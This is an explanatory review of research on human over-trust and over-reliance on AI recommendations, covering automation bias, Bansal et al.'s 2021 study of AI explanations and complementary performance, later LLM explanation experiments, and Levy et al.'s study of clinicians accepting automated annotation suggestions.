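# Over-trust in AI-assisted decisions, and how to tell it from reasonable deference

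## Trust, reliance, agreement and deference: the basic distinctions

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of doctors who plan care using software that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, and judges who decide on bail using software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, but in experiments people often accept wrong recommendations. Researchers have studied this failure since the 1990s, at first among pilots with automated warning systems and recently among people who consult language models. It is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to misplaced trust, because anyone who follows a usually reliable adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice, and may have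 had no better option.

A doctor reading a chest scan might sign an AI's diagnosis of a probable tumour for different reasons. She may see the tumour herself, and would have written the same diagnosis without the AI. She may miss it at first, then look again at a shadow the AI highlighted behind a rib and become convinced. She may be unable to tell, but sign because she knows the AI was right on 95 of the last 100 similar scans. Or she may be unable to tell and know nothing about the AI's record, but sign because the software looks professional and the clinic is running late.

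All four stories end in *agreement*, meaning that the human's final answer matches the AI's, for whatever reason. *Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the AI's answer determine one's own. The doctor who saw the tumour herself did not rely on the AI. *Deference* is adopting an answer because the AI gave it, not because one has worked it out. Philosophers use the word in a related way; *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines how much special weight a person should give to a recognised authority's view. The doctor who found the shadow behind the rib is harder to classify. An observer who saw her change her mind would record reliance, but she did not defer, because she can now defend the diagnosis by pointing to the scan. The last two doctors both deferred and differ only in what they knew about the AI.

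*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the AI's answers will be good. This definition follows Lee and See (2004), whose review *Trust in automation* is the basis for much of the later work. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they separate it from reliance because other things also affect what people do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A person may also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, however, treats the distance people move towards an AI's advice as a behavioural measure of trust. On that measure, a doctor who signs off on the AI's advice to save time would score the same as one who thinks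 highly of the software.

Finally, *over-trust* means believing the AI is more reliable than one's evidence supports, either in general or in the case at hand. The doctor who signed without knowing anything about the AI's record over-trusted it if she believed it was reliable. If she signed only because she wanted to go home, her fault was something other than over-trust.

### Two meanings of over-reliance

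"Over-reliance" is the most confusing word in this literature. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is commonly defined as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives much the same definition, using the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis. Experimenters mostly use the first half of this definition. They know the right answers, so they can count how often a participant ends up with the AI's wrong one.

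Counting how often people follow wrong advice is useful, but calling every such case over-reliance assumes that following the advice was a mistake. Suppose an AI is right on 90 scans in 100, a doctor alone would be right on 70, and nothing on the screen or in her training helps her tell which ten the AI got wrong. She makes ten errors if she always follows the AI and thirty if she uses only her own judgment. Following the AI is clearly the better policy, yet on the common definition she has over-relied ten times. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed separate terms for the two ways of judging her. *Outcome-graded* reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, and *strategy-graded* reliance on whether following it was a good strategy given what she could expect beforehand.

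Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an outcome-graded count, which they call the traditional view. It treats any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the participant chose that answer alone before seeing the AI give the same one. In that case, the AI may have had no influence on the participant.

Below, *acceptance of wrong advice* means following a recommendation that turns out to be false, which is what experimenters count. *Over-reliance* means following the AI more often than a rational person with the same information would, and *under-reliance* means following it less often. Much of the literature calls any acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance, so its findings need to be restated in these terms before anyone draws a conclusion about trust from them. The definition used here also covers cases that the common one leaves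 out. For example, a doctor who is right on 80 scans in 100 but always signs the output of a tool that is right on 60 is over-relying even when the tool is right.

### Automation bias

Most of these ideas predate current AI systems and come from research on automation in aircraft, ships and industrial plants. Lee and See describe pilots who did not take over as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Engineers call the over-reliance in the first two cases *misuse* and the rejection in the third *disuse*.

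Psychologists call one form of misuse *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) applied the term to errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". One kind, the *commission error*, is following a wrong cue, such as treating a tumour that is not there because the software marked one. The other, the *omission error*, is missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it.

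In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended the response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

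The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, so a general overestimate of its reliability cannot explain their errors. Relying on the aid also helped them overall, since they gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group. Their mistake, if it was one, was not glancing at a gauge that they knew to be perfect, and the joystick task was competing for their attention the whole time.

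A follow-up experiment in the same report tested some remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Warning the students in advance about both errors cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

Professionals can also rely too much on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Their reliance on the message therefore did not come from a considered belief that it was sufficient.

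Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that the term "over-reliance" is misleading because it suggests a cause, complacency, that may be absent. They studied specialists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and the harmful effects could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool. One mechanism they propose doesn't involve trust. Dismissing false marks takes time and attention, which leaves less of both for the rest of the image. They also cite other researchers' suggestion that busy operators know an aid is unreliable but use it anyway to save effort for other work, which could be reasonable.

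Lee and See proposed that designers aim for trust that matches what the machine can do. They call this match *calibration*. Trust above the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also define *resolution*, which is how much a person's trust varies with the automation's capability. A doctor with poor resolution trusts a tool about equally on the scans it handles well and on those it handles badly.

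Their definition of overtrust differs in one respect from the one above, since they compare trust with the machine's actual capability rather than with the person's evidence. The two comparisons usually give the same result, but not if a hospital tests a tool thoroughly and a new scanner then makes it perform worse without anyone noticing. The doctor now trusts the tool more than its capability warrants, but not more than her evidence warrants until she sees some sign of trouble. A designer needs to fix the gap between trust and capability, but the doctor's evidence matters more when deciding whether she made a mistake.

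### The judge-advisor experiment

To learn whether advice changed a person's answer, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered without it. The usual method, the *judge-advisor system*, comes from research on advice between people. A participant (the judge) answers a question, receives someone else's answer, and then answers again. If she first estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, hears 600, and settles on 470, she has moved 35% of the way toward the advice.

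Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved their initial estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. A diagnosis has no halfway point, so researchers look at whether the participant switches. This design is now standard for AI advice too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer, saw the advice and then answered again.

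An experimenter who records each doctor's answer before showing the AI's can identify the doctor who had already seen the tumour. The other three remain hard to separate, because each would switch from "unsure" to "tumour" after seeing the AI's answer. The experimenter needs some evidence of whether a doctor checked the reason to tell persuasion from deference, and a record of what each deferring doctor knew about the AI to tell those two apart.

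Even the first answer may differ from what the person would have said alone. Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that a mammogram reader who knows the software's marks are coming may let a borderline case pass on first reading and wait to see whether the software marks it. The same reader might have called the patient back if working without the software.

### Complementary performance

Whether accepting some wrong advice is worth it depends on how well the person and the AI perform together. Bansal and colleagues set the standard many researchers now use, *complementary performance*, which means that the two together do better than either does alone.

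Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge the same 100 scans as tumour or no tumour. The doctor alone gets 80 right and the AI alone gets 85. Both are right on 70 scans and both are wrong on five. They disagree on the other 25, where the AI is right on 15 and the doctor on ten. If she always defers on those 25, the pair scores 85, the same as the AI alone. To beat 85, she has to side with the correct answer on more than 15 of them. If she does so on 20, the pair scores 90. This takes *discrimination*, the ability to tell when the AI is right from when it is wrong. If she keeps her own answer whenever they agree, the pair can score at most 95, because their agreement gives her no sign of the five errors they share.

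People working with an AI are sometimes more accurate than either would be alone, and sometimes less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%, so the AI's help made people more accurate, but the AI was more accurate without them. Bansal and colleagues noticed that many studies had reported this kind of result as a success for AI explanations. In one of those studies, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was off by $200,000.

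The hotel-review pattern is typical. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the group behind the 2024 meta-analysis, found that people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. In the earlier analysis, the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but outperformed both when the person was stronger.

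A shortfall of this kind comes from overruling the AI, though it is easy to mistake for over-reliance. Participants scored 69% on the hotel reviews, but would have scored 73% if they had copied the AI every time. Since each review had only two possible answers, they must have overruled more correct AI answers than incorrect ones.

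## Bansal et al. (2021): explanations and agreement

Having an AI explain each recommendation is one way to help people catch its mistakes. A doctor who sees that the software based its diagnosis on a smudge can reject the diagnosis. By 2020 several experiments seemed to support this idea, since people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in these experiments, as in the house-price study, the AI did better still by itself.

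When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that gets them to copy it more often will raise their scores. A convincing explanation could do this even if it didn't help them spot wrong recommendations. Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Someone who always copied the AI would score about as well as someone who ignored it. To do better than both, a participant would need some ability to tell the AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

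### The experiment

The study had 1,626 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Of these, 566 judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, 552 did the same with book reviews, and 508 answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant worked in only one condition, and each condition had about 100 people. Participants first had to pass a short screening. The pass rate was 84% for the reviews and 35% for the LSAT.

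In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions. The researchers then picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI was right on 42 of each (84%), leaving out any review whose sentiment was unclear. They also picked 20 four-choice LSAT questions, and the AI was right on 13 (65%). The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, further trained for each task.

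In each task, one group worked alone. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and its *confidence*, a percentage meant to indicate how likely the recommendation was to be right. The other groups saw both, plus an explanation. Some saw reasons for the AI's top answer only. Others saw reasons for its top two answers, which gave them an argument against the recommendation too. The rest saw *adaptive explanations*, which covered only the top answer when the AI's confidence was high and the top two when it was low.

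For the reviews, explanations highlighted in colour the words that had influenced the AI most, as estimated by a standard method called LIME. In case these highlights were too poor to be useful, another group in each review task saw adaptive explanations made of phrases that a researcher had chosen by hand. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so people wrote all of them. One researcher shortened the explanations in an exam preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher invented an argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone and about as short. Participants whose AI recommended a wrong LSAT answer therefore read an argument for it that was written to resemble the genuine explanations.

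The adaptive version was based on a pilot experiment on beer reviews, with 50 people in each of three groups and a simpler AI. Explaining the top answer had slightly improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Explaining two answers had weakened this effect. The researchers hoped to keep the benefit without the harm by explaining two answers only when the AI was unsure. They set the cut-off for the reviews at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, which split each set of 50 reviews in half. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half.

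Participants in the review tasks learned after each answer whether it was correct. They earned five cents for every correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. The AI was right only 84% of the time, so nobody could earn a bonus by just copying it. The incentive to outperform the AI was weaker on the LSAT, where bonuses started at 30%, 50% and 85% correct and copying the AI was enough to earn the first two.

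Unlike a judge-advisor experiment, this study showed all the advice together with the question, so nobody knows what a given participant would have answered alone. Researchers have to infer reliance by comparing groups, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did when it reused the review data.

### Overall accuracy

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the top answer were right 88% of the time. In every condition of all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. This is unusual, since *AutoAnalysis* found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

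The benefit varied between tasks. Showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence raised accuracy over the unaided group by 20.1% in relative terms on the LSAT, but by only 2.2% on book reviews. People had less to gain on the reviews. Berger and colleagues put their unaided accuracy there at 88%, already above the AI's, and the AI was rarely right on the reviews that people found hard, so it could correct few of their mistakes.

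Bansal and colleagues compared average accuracy between conditions using t-tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither explaining the top answer nor giving adaptive explanations changed accuracy significantly in any task, compared with showing confidence alone. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between explaining one answer and two, or between the AI's highlights and those chosen by hand. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect, but a large benefit is unlikely. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, estimated from the same review data that the explanations changed accuracy by between minus two points and plus one.

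Confidence scores were also a hard baseline to beat. Suppose a participant copied the AI on the 25 beer reviews where it was more confident, 24 of which it got right, and judged the other 25 alone. If the participant matched the unaided average of 82% on those, their total would be about 89%, which is what people with the confidence score achieved. This assumes that the reviews the AI was unsure about were no harder than usual for people, and participants may not have followed such a rule, but it shows how much a person could gain from the score without reading any explanation.

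Fok and Weld, who co-wrote the study, later qualified its findings in a survey of the field. The pairs with explanations achieved complementary performance, but so did the pairs without them, so the result can't be attributed to the explanations. The study also had no group that saw a recommendation without a confidence score, so it cannot show whether explanations would have helped people who had no score to rely on.

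### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. This pattern is more worrying than the average, which combines the two cases. The explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

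In the book review task, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer improved accuracy by about five points over showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues write in their summary that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness", but this fits only two of their three tasks.

Bansal et al. suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and that participants who noticed a few learned to rely on the AI less. That may explain why participants judging book reviews relied on it less in general. It does not obviously explain the five-point difference, because the confidence-only group judged the same reviews, with the same AI mistakes and the same feedback. Perhaps the highlights made a bad recommendation look worse by drawing attention to words that plainly didn't support it, but the experiment didn't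 test this.

These split results also have weaker support than the overall ones. Bansal and colleagues describe the differences between right and wrong recommendations without reporting significance tests for them. Although each condition had about 100 people, the results for wrong advice come from only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. Five percentage points across eight book reviews is less than half a review per participant. A different set of AI mistakes might have given a different result, as the contrast between beer and books suggests.

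If the pattern on beer reviews is real, it is worse than a uniform increase in agreement. A review has two possible answers, so agreeing with the AI is correct whenever the AI is, and the AI was right on 84% of them. Suppose explanations raised agreement by *x* percentage points when the AI was right and by *y* points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy would change by 0.84*x* − 0.16*y*. If both rose by five points, accuracy would rise by 3.4 points. It actually fell from 89% to 88%. To cancel the gain from *x*, *y* has to be more than five times as large, so any extra agreement must have been mostly with the AI's mistakes. One likely reason is that people already accepted most of the correct recommendations.

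Adaptive explanations shifted agreement in the intended direction. When the AI was unsure, people who saw arguments for two answers agreed with it less often than people who saw an argument for one. The researchers did not test this difference, and it was not enough to raise overall accuracy. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Adaptive explanations also gave people no warning when the AI was highly confident but wrong.

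### Was this over-trust?

On two of three tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. They describe this as an increase in "blind trust", which is a broader claim than their data support. They did not ask participants how reliable they thought the AI was, so we don't know whether explanations raised that estimate or raised it too far. Participants were not following the AI blindly, either. Those who saw explanations of its top answer scored 88% on the beer reviews, and always following the AI would have scored 84%.

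Some of the extra agreement may not have been deference. One of the study's examples is a book review with a positive first sentence and a negative ending. If the AI highlights only the positive sentence, a reader may stop there and conclude that the reviewer liked the book. That reader has formed her own judgment from evidence she could point to. Her mistake was letting the AI choose which part she read. An explanation of the top two answers would have highlighted the ending as well, which may be why it seemed to do less harm in the pilot.

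Participants' written answers make this plausible. After the tasks, the researchers asked everyone who had worked with the AI how they used it, and classified 409 of the answers. In the review tasks, about 30% of those who mentioned the explanations had used them to read faster, and 17% had used them to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT, where checking an argument takes much more work than glancing at a highlighted phrase, only 2% had used them to check the reasoning.

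Most people reported something between copying the AI and ignoring it. A quarter decided for themselves before looking at the recommendation, while others started from the recommendation and then read the text. Another 13% went with the AI when they couldn't decide. The share who mostly ignored it was 11% on the LSAT, 23% on beer reviews and 30% on book reviews, so people tended to ignore the AI less on tasks where it could help more. Some changed their approach during the task. One person reading book reviews stopped relying on the AI after following it to two wrong answers, while another who kept getting beer reviews wrong switched to copying it every time.

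About a fifth mentioned the confidence score, and the share was the same whether or not they had seen explanations. Some had a fixed cut-off. "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it," one wrote, using the AI's on-screen name. That is a sensible kind of deference, since most of the AI's mistakes came with lower confidence. These are people's own accounts, given after the task, and may not match what they did on a particular review.

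Participants also liked the explanations more than their own accuracy justified. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gaps were similar on the other two tasks. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and ran no statistical tests on them. Still, accuracy was no better in the groups that gave higher ratings. A company that judged its explanations by asking users whether they helped could easily have picked the wrong design.

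### Limits and later experiments

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize. Their participants were crowd workers doing tasks that need no special training, so a doctor reading scans might treat explanations differently. They measured accuracy but not speed, although some participants valued the highlights for saving time. They tested only two kinds of explanation, highlights and short written arguments. Participants saw the recommendation alongside the question, so they may have anchored on it, giving too much weight to the first answer they saw. The selection of items also matters, because real product reviews are often ambiguous and real AI tools are seldom exactly as accurate as their users.

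More recent experiments have tested explanations written by much stronger language models, and the closest to a repetition is *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). It asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Their comparison group saw no confidence score, so the result extends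 the 2021 finding to a comparison with people who saw only a recommendation.

Bansal et al. (2021) did not test whether explanations increase agreement with an AI more when its advice is right than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did, using an AI that drew on more than one kind of input and gave advice with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations significantly raised the rate at which people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. The effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

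*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the explanation of the top two answers. On 191 hard questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7% alone. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, where the AI was wrong. Seeing an alternative mostly helped people adopt good answers, and there was no clear evidence that it helped them catch bad ones.

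The strongest opposing evidence comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5, and reused the expert explanations from the 2021 study. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the recommendation | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
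|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The 2021 expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations made more use of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues had hoped to find this improvement in discrimination. These students' overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other group, and well above the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

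The experiment was small, with 20 students per group and only four wrong recommendations, and no group worked alone, so it cannot establish complementary performance. Cohen and colleagues also found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where 100 students had to identify the missing panel in a pattern. Students who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, recovered from only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest one possible reason: written arguments suit problems made of arguments, while readers must translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes before they can use it. The quality of the explanations may also matter. A researcher wrote the 2021 arguments for wrong answers to resemble those for right ones, whereas a model's own argument for a wrong answer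 may contain an error that a careful reader can spot.

The newer work also gives reason to doubt the confidence score, which worked so well in 2021. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted their review model's scores to match how often it was right. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, and students who saw those probabilities did no better than students who saw only the recommendation. Xu and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Deferring whenever the score was high would have worked well with the 2021 review model but would be unreliable with these newer ones.

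AI has also become much better at the LSAT since the 2021 study, whose model got 65% of its questions right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a language model answering an entire official LSAT without an error. Researchers can still match the accuracy of people and AI on such a task by choosing questions the model gets wrong. But someone using a model that makes almost no mistakes would do best to accept its answer nearly every time, and an explanation that only made her agree more often would usually improve her answers.

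## Levy et al. (2021): clinicians and automated suggestions

Bansal and colleagues' participants had no special training, and the experimenters chose every question they answered. Professional work often differs on both counts. A doctor reading a patient's file has years of training and must work out for herself what to notice. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) gave people with medical training a task in which they had to find the questions as well as answer them. The researchers could then examine separately how participants handled the software's wrong suggestions and what they did about things it had missed.

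### The task

The task was clinical text annotation, which turns doctors' notes into data that a computer can search. Researchers want this data to match patients to drug trials, for example, or to spot side effects. An annotator first marks each stretch of text that names a clinical concept, then gives each one a label from a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the sample text "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc.", the correct labels are patient for *Pt*, carboplatin (a chemotherapy drug) for *carbo*, intra-arterial for *ia*, triple-negative breast cancer for *TNBC* and discontinue for *dc*.

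Both steps take judgment. "Dc" can also mean discharge or Doctor of Chiropractic. "Pt" can mean physical therapist. It can also mean prothrombin time, a measure of blood clotting, as Agrawal shows in the lecture *Topics in Machine Learning*, which uses the same sentence. Terms can also overlap. "Dirty UA" means an abnormal urine screening, but "UA" alone means urinalysis, so an annotator may need to mark both.

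Levy and colleagues worried about reliance because software at the time got only about half of the concepts in a note fully right, and people annotated notes by hand mainly to train something better. If annotators mostly repeat the current software's suggestions, the next version learns the same mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

Levy et al. call their 18 participants clinicians, but only four had finished medical school. The other 14 were in their third or fourth year. They came from nine American institutions, earned $20 an hour and worked for about eight hours each, long enough to get bored. Before each stage they practised on short passages and saw the correct answers afterwards. The software's practice suggestions were wrong about as often as those in the real notes, so participants had a fair chance to learn how reliable it was.

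### Stage 1: a list of ten labels

In the first stage, participants marked every term themselves. Five then had to find each label with a search box. Another six also saw ten labels the software recommended for each term, and could search if they didn't like any of them. The last seven saw the same lists, except that the experimenters had deleted the right label in a quarter of the less obvious cases, where the text did not directly match an entry in the vocabulary. The full lists contained a right label 83% of the time and the reduced lists 73%.

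Levy and colleagues used searching as a measure of trust because someone who trusts the list has less reason to look beyond it. Earlier studies had mostly asked people how much they trusted a system. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) criticises such questionnaires because people differ in how they see themselves and may give the answer they think is desirable. Levy and colleagues' annotation tool instead recorded each search automatically.

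| How often users searched beyond the list | Right label in both groups' lists | Right label in neither list | Right label deleted from the reduced lists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lists | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Reduced lists | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Users seldom searched when the right label was shown to them and usually searched when it wasn't. They distinguished well between the two cases, which is hard to reconcile with blind trust. When the software didn't suggest the right label, people with lists also did about as well as people without them, and all three groups correctly annotated roughly half of those terms.

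A low search rate is weak evidence of trust when the list is right. A doctor who sees "carboplatin" in the list and clicks on it has probably recognised the drug and has no need to search. She agrees with the software but isn't deferring to it. The rate is better evidence when the list is wrong, because a user who doesn't search has then settled for a poor label or decided that no good one exists.

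Expertise may explain why searching depended so much on the list. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a similar measure with 199 members of the public, who answered six factual questions using a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A browser extension logged the pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mainly on their attitudes, including their general trust in chatbots, and less on the answer, with some people always checking and others never doing so. A medical student can see that a list lacks the drug she has in mind, but few people know which country has the most forest per person, so they can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, so experience with the chatbot may have affected the replies.

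The deleted labels caused the most trouble. On the affected terms, users with reduced lists were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some labelled "echo" as ultrasonography when a search would have found "echocardiogram". One decided that "Diastolic CHF", a form of heart failure, had no label. Levy and colleagues think users expected the software to cover these terms, and so were less inclined to search when the right label didn't appear. Users searched in 73% of these cases, compared with 82% of cases where the software had no suggestions, a statistically significant difference.

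That difference can explain only part of the loss in accuracy. People who had only the search box scored about 76%. If searches succeeded at that rate, searching in 73% of cases would give about 55% right answers, close to what happened, and searching in 82% would have given about 62%. By this estimate, misplaced expectations lowered accuracy by roughly seven points. The rest of the loss came from users skipping the search almost a fifth of the time even when the list was plainly no help.

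Some of those who settled may have inferred that a label missing from a good list probably doesn't exist. That inference can be sensible, but it was weak here because they had seen in the practice passages that the right label was often missing, and a search took only seconds.

Overall, the lists were useful. The median time to label a term fell from six seconds to three. People with full lists made 375 annotations on average, compared with 337 for those without, and their median score was 80% of the reference annotations, compared with 76%. The difference in scores was not significant, but nothing suggested that the lists made people's annotations worse.

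### Stage 2: annotations filled in beforehand

The same participants came back for about three more hours. Everyone now had the full lists, and most also saw some terms that the software had already boxed and labelled. They could accept, change or delete these annotations with a click. *PRAnCER*, the web page for the tool, explains that the annotations let people put their time and energy into harder examples.

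The software filled in a term only when the text exactly matched an entry in the vocabulary. These matches covered 76% of the 449 terms in the reference answers, and 85% of the labels the software attached were right. Four people saw these suggestions unchanged. Five saw them with a flag showing whether the software's confidence in the label was high or low. Another five saw them with extra boxes, copied from real mistakes by two existing programs, around text that was not a proper clinical term. Three worked without suggestions. These groups add up to 17, but Levy and colleagues write that the same 18 people took part and do not explain the difference.

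Users who were shown suggested labels accepted more than 99% of the correct ones. The median user also accepted 17% of the wrong ones, or eight or nine out of about 50, and caught the rest. The study therefore doesn't show that clinicians accept whatever a computer suggests.

The errors they did miss look like the result of haste. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as a kind of mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a patient with apical ballooning, which is a heart condition. A colour code on the screen showed the category of each label, and one click would have brought up the definition. These people knew enough to reject the labels, so they are unlikely to have considered them and decided to defer to the software.

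Most participants accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted only 8% and another 58%. Skill does not seem to explain the difference, since the person who accepted 8% had scored below average for their group in the first stage and the one who accepted 58% had scored above it. However, with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between skill and acceptance. Speed may matter more, since the fastest users tended to make more mistakes and the person with the second-lowest acceptance rate took almost twice as long as the median user.

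The confidence flags had no noticeable effect, even though labels marked as high confidence were right 90% of the time and the others 70%. Unlike some of Bansal and colleagues' participants, the clinicians said they paid the flags little attention, perhaps because they could judge most labels for themselves. Levy and colleagues also suspect that the flags were too easy to overlook.

Users were somewhat worse at removing boxes that should not have been there. The five who saw such boxes kept a third of them on average. (The paper gives the number of these boxes as 21 in one place and 32 in another.) Two of the five kept a box around "conditions. Exam", which spans two sentences. Nobody in the other groups marked this phrase or the other examples the paper lists, so the suggestions caused these errors. They are commission errors like those Skitka found with her flight simulator.

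### The terms the software left out

The more serious effect appeared in the 24% of terms that the software had not filled in. The median user with suggestions marked 58% of these, while the median user without suggestions marked 74%. The second figure comes from only three people, but Levy and colleagues also compared each participant's results with their own from the first stage, using terms that the software would have left out there too. Between the stages, people without suggestions improved by 4% on average, while people with suggestions got worse by 12%, and only one of them improved. Levy and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points, but they appear to be, judging from the individual results.

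The loss was greatest for terms made of several words. Users with suggestions marked 31% of these terms, while users without suggestions marked 64%. All three people who worked without suggestions marked "decompensated CHF", but only half of the others did. The software had already boxed "CHF", which is in the vocabulary, and this may have made the whole phrase look finished to someone scanning the page. Levy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

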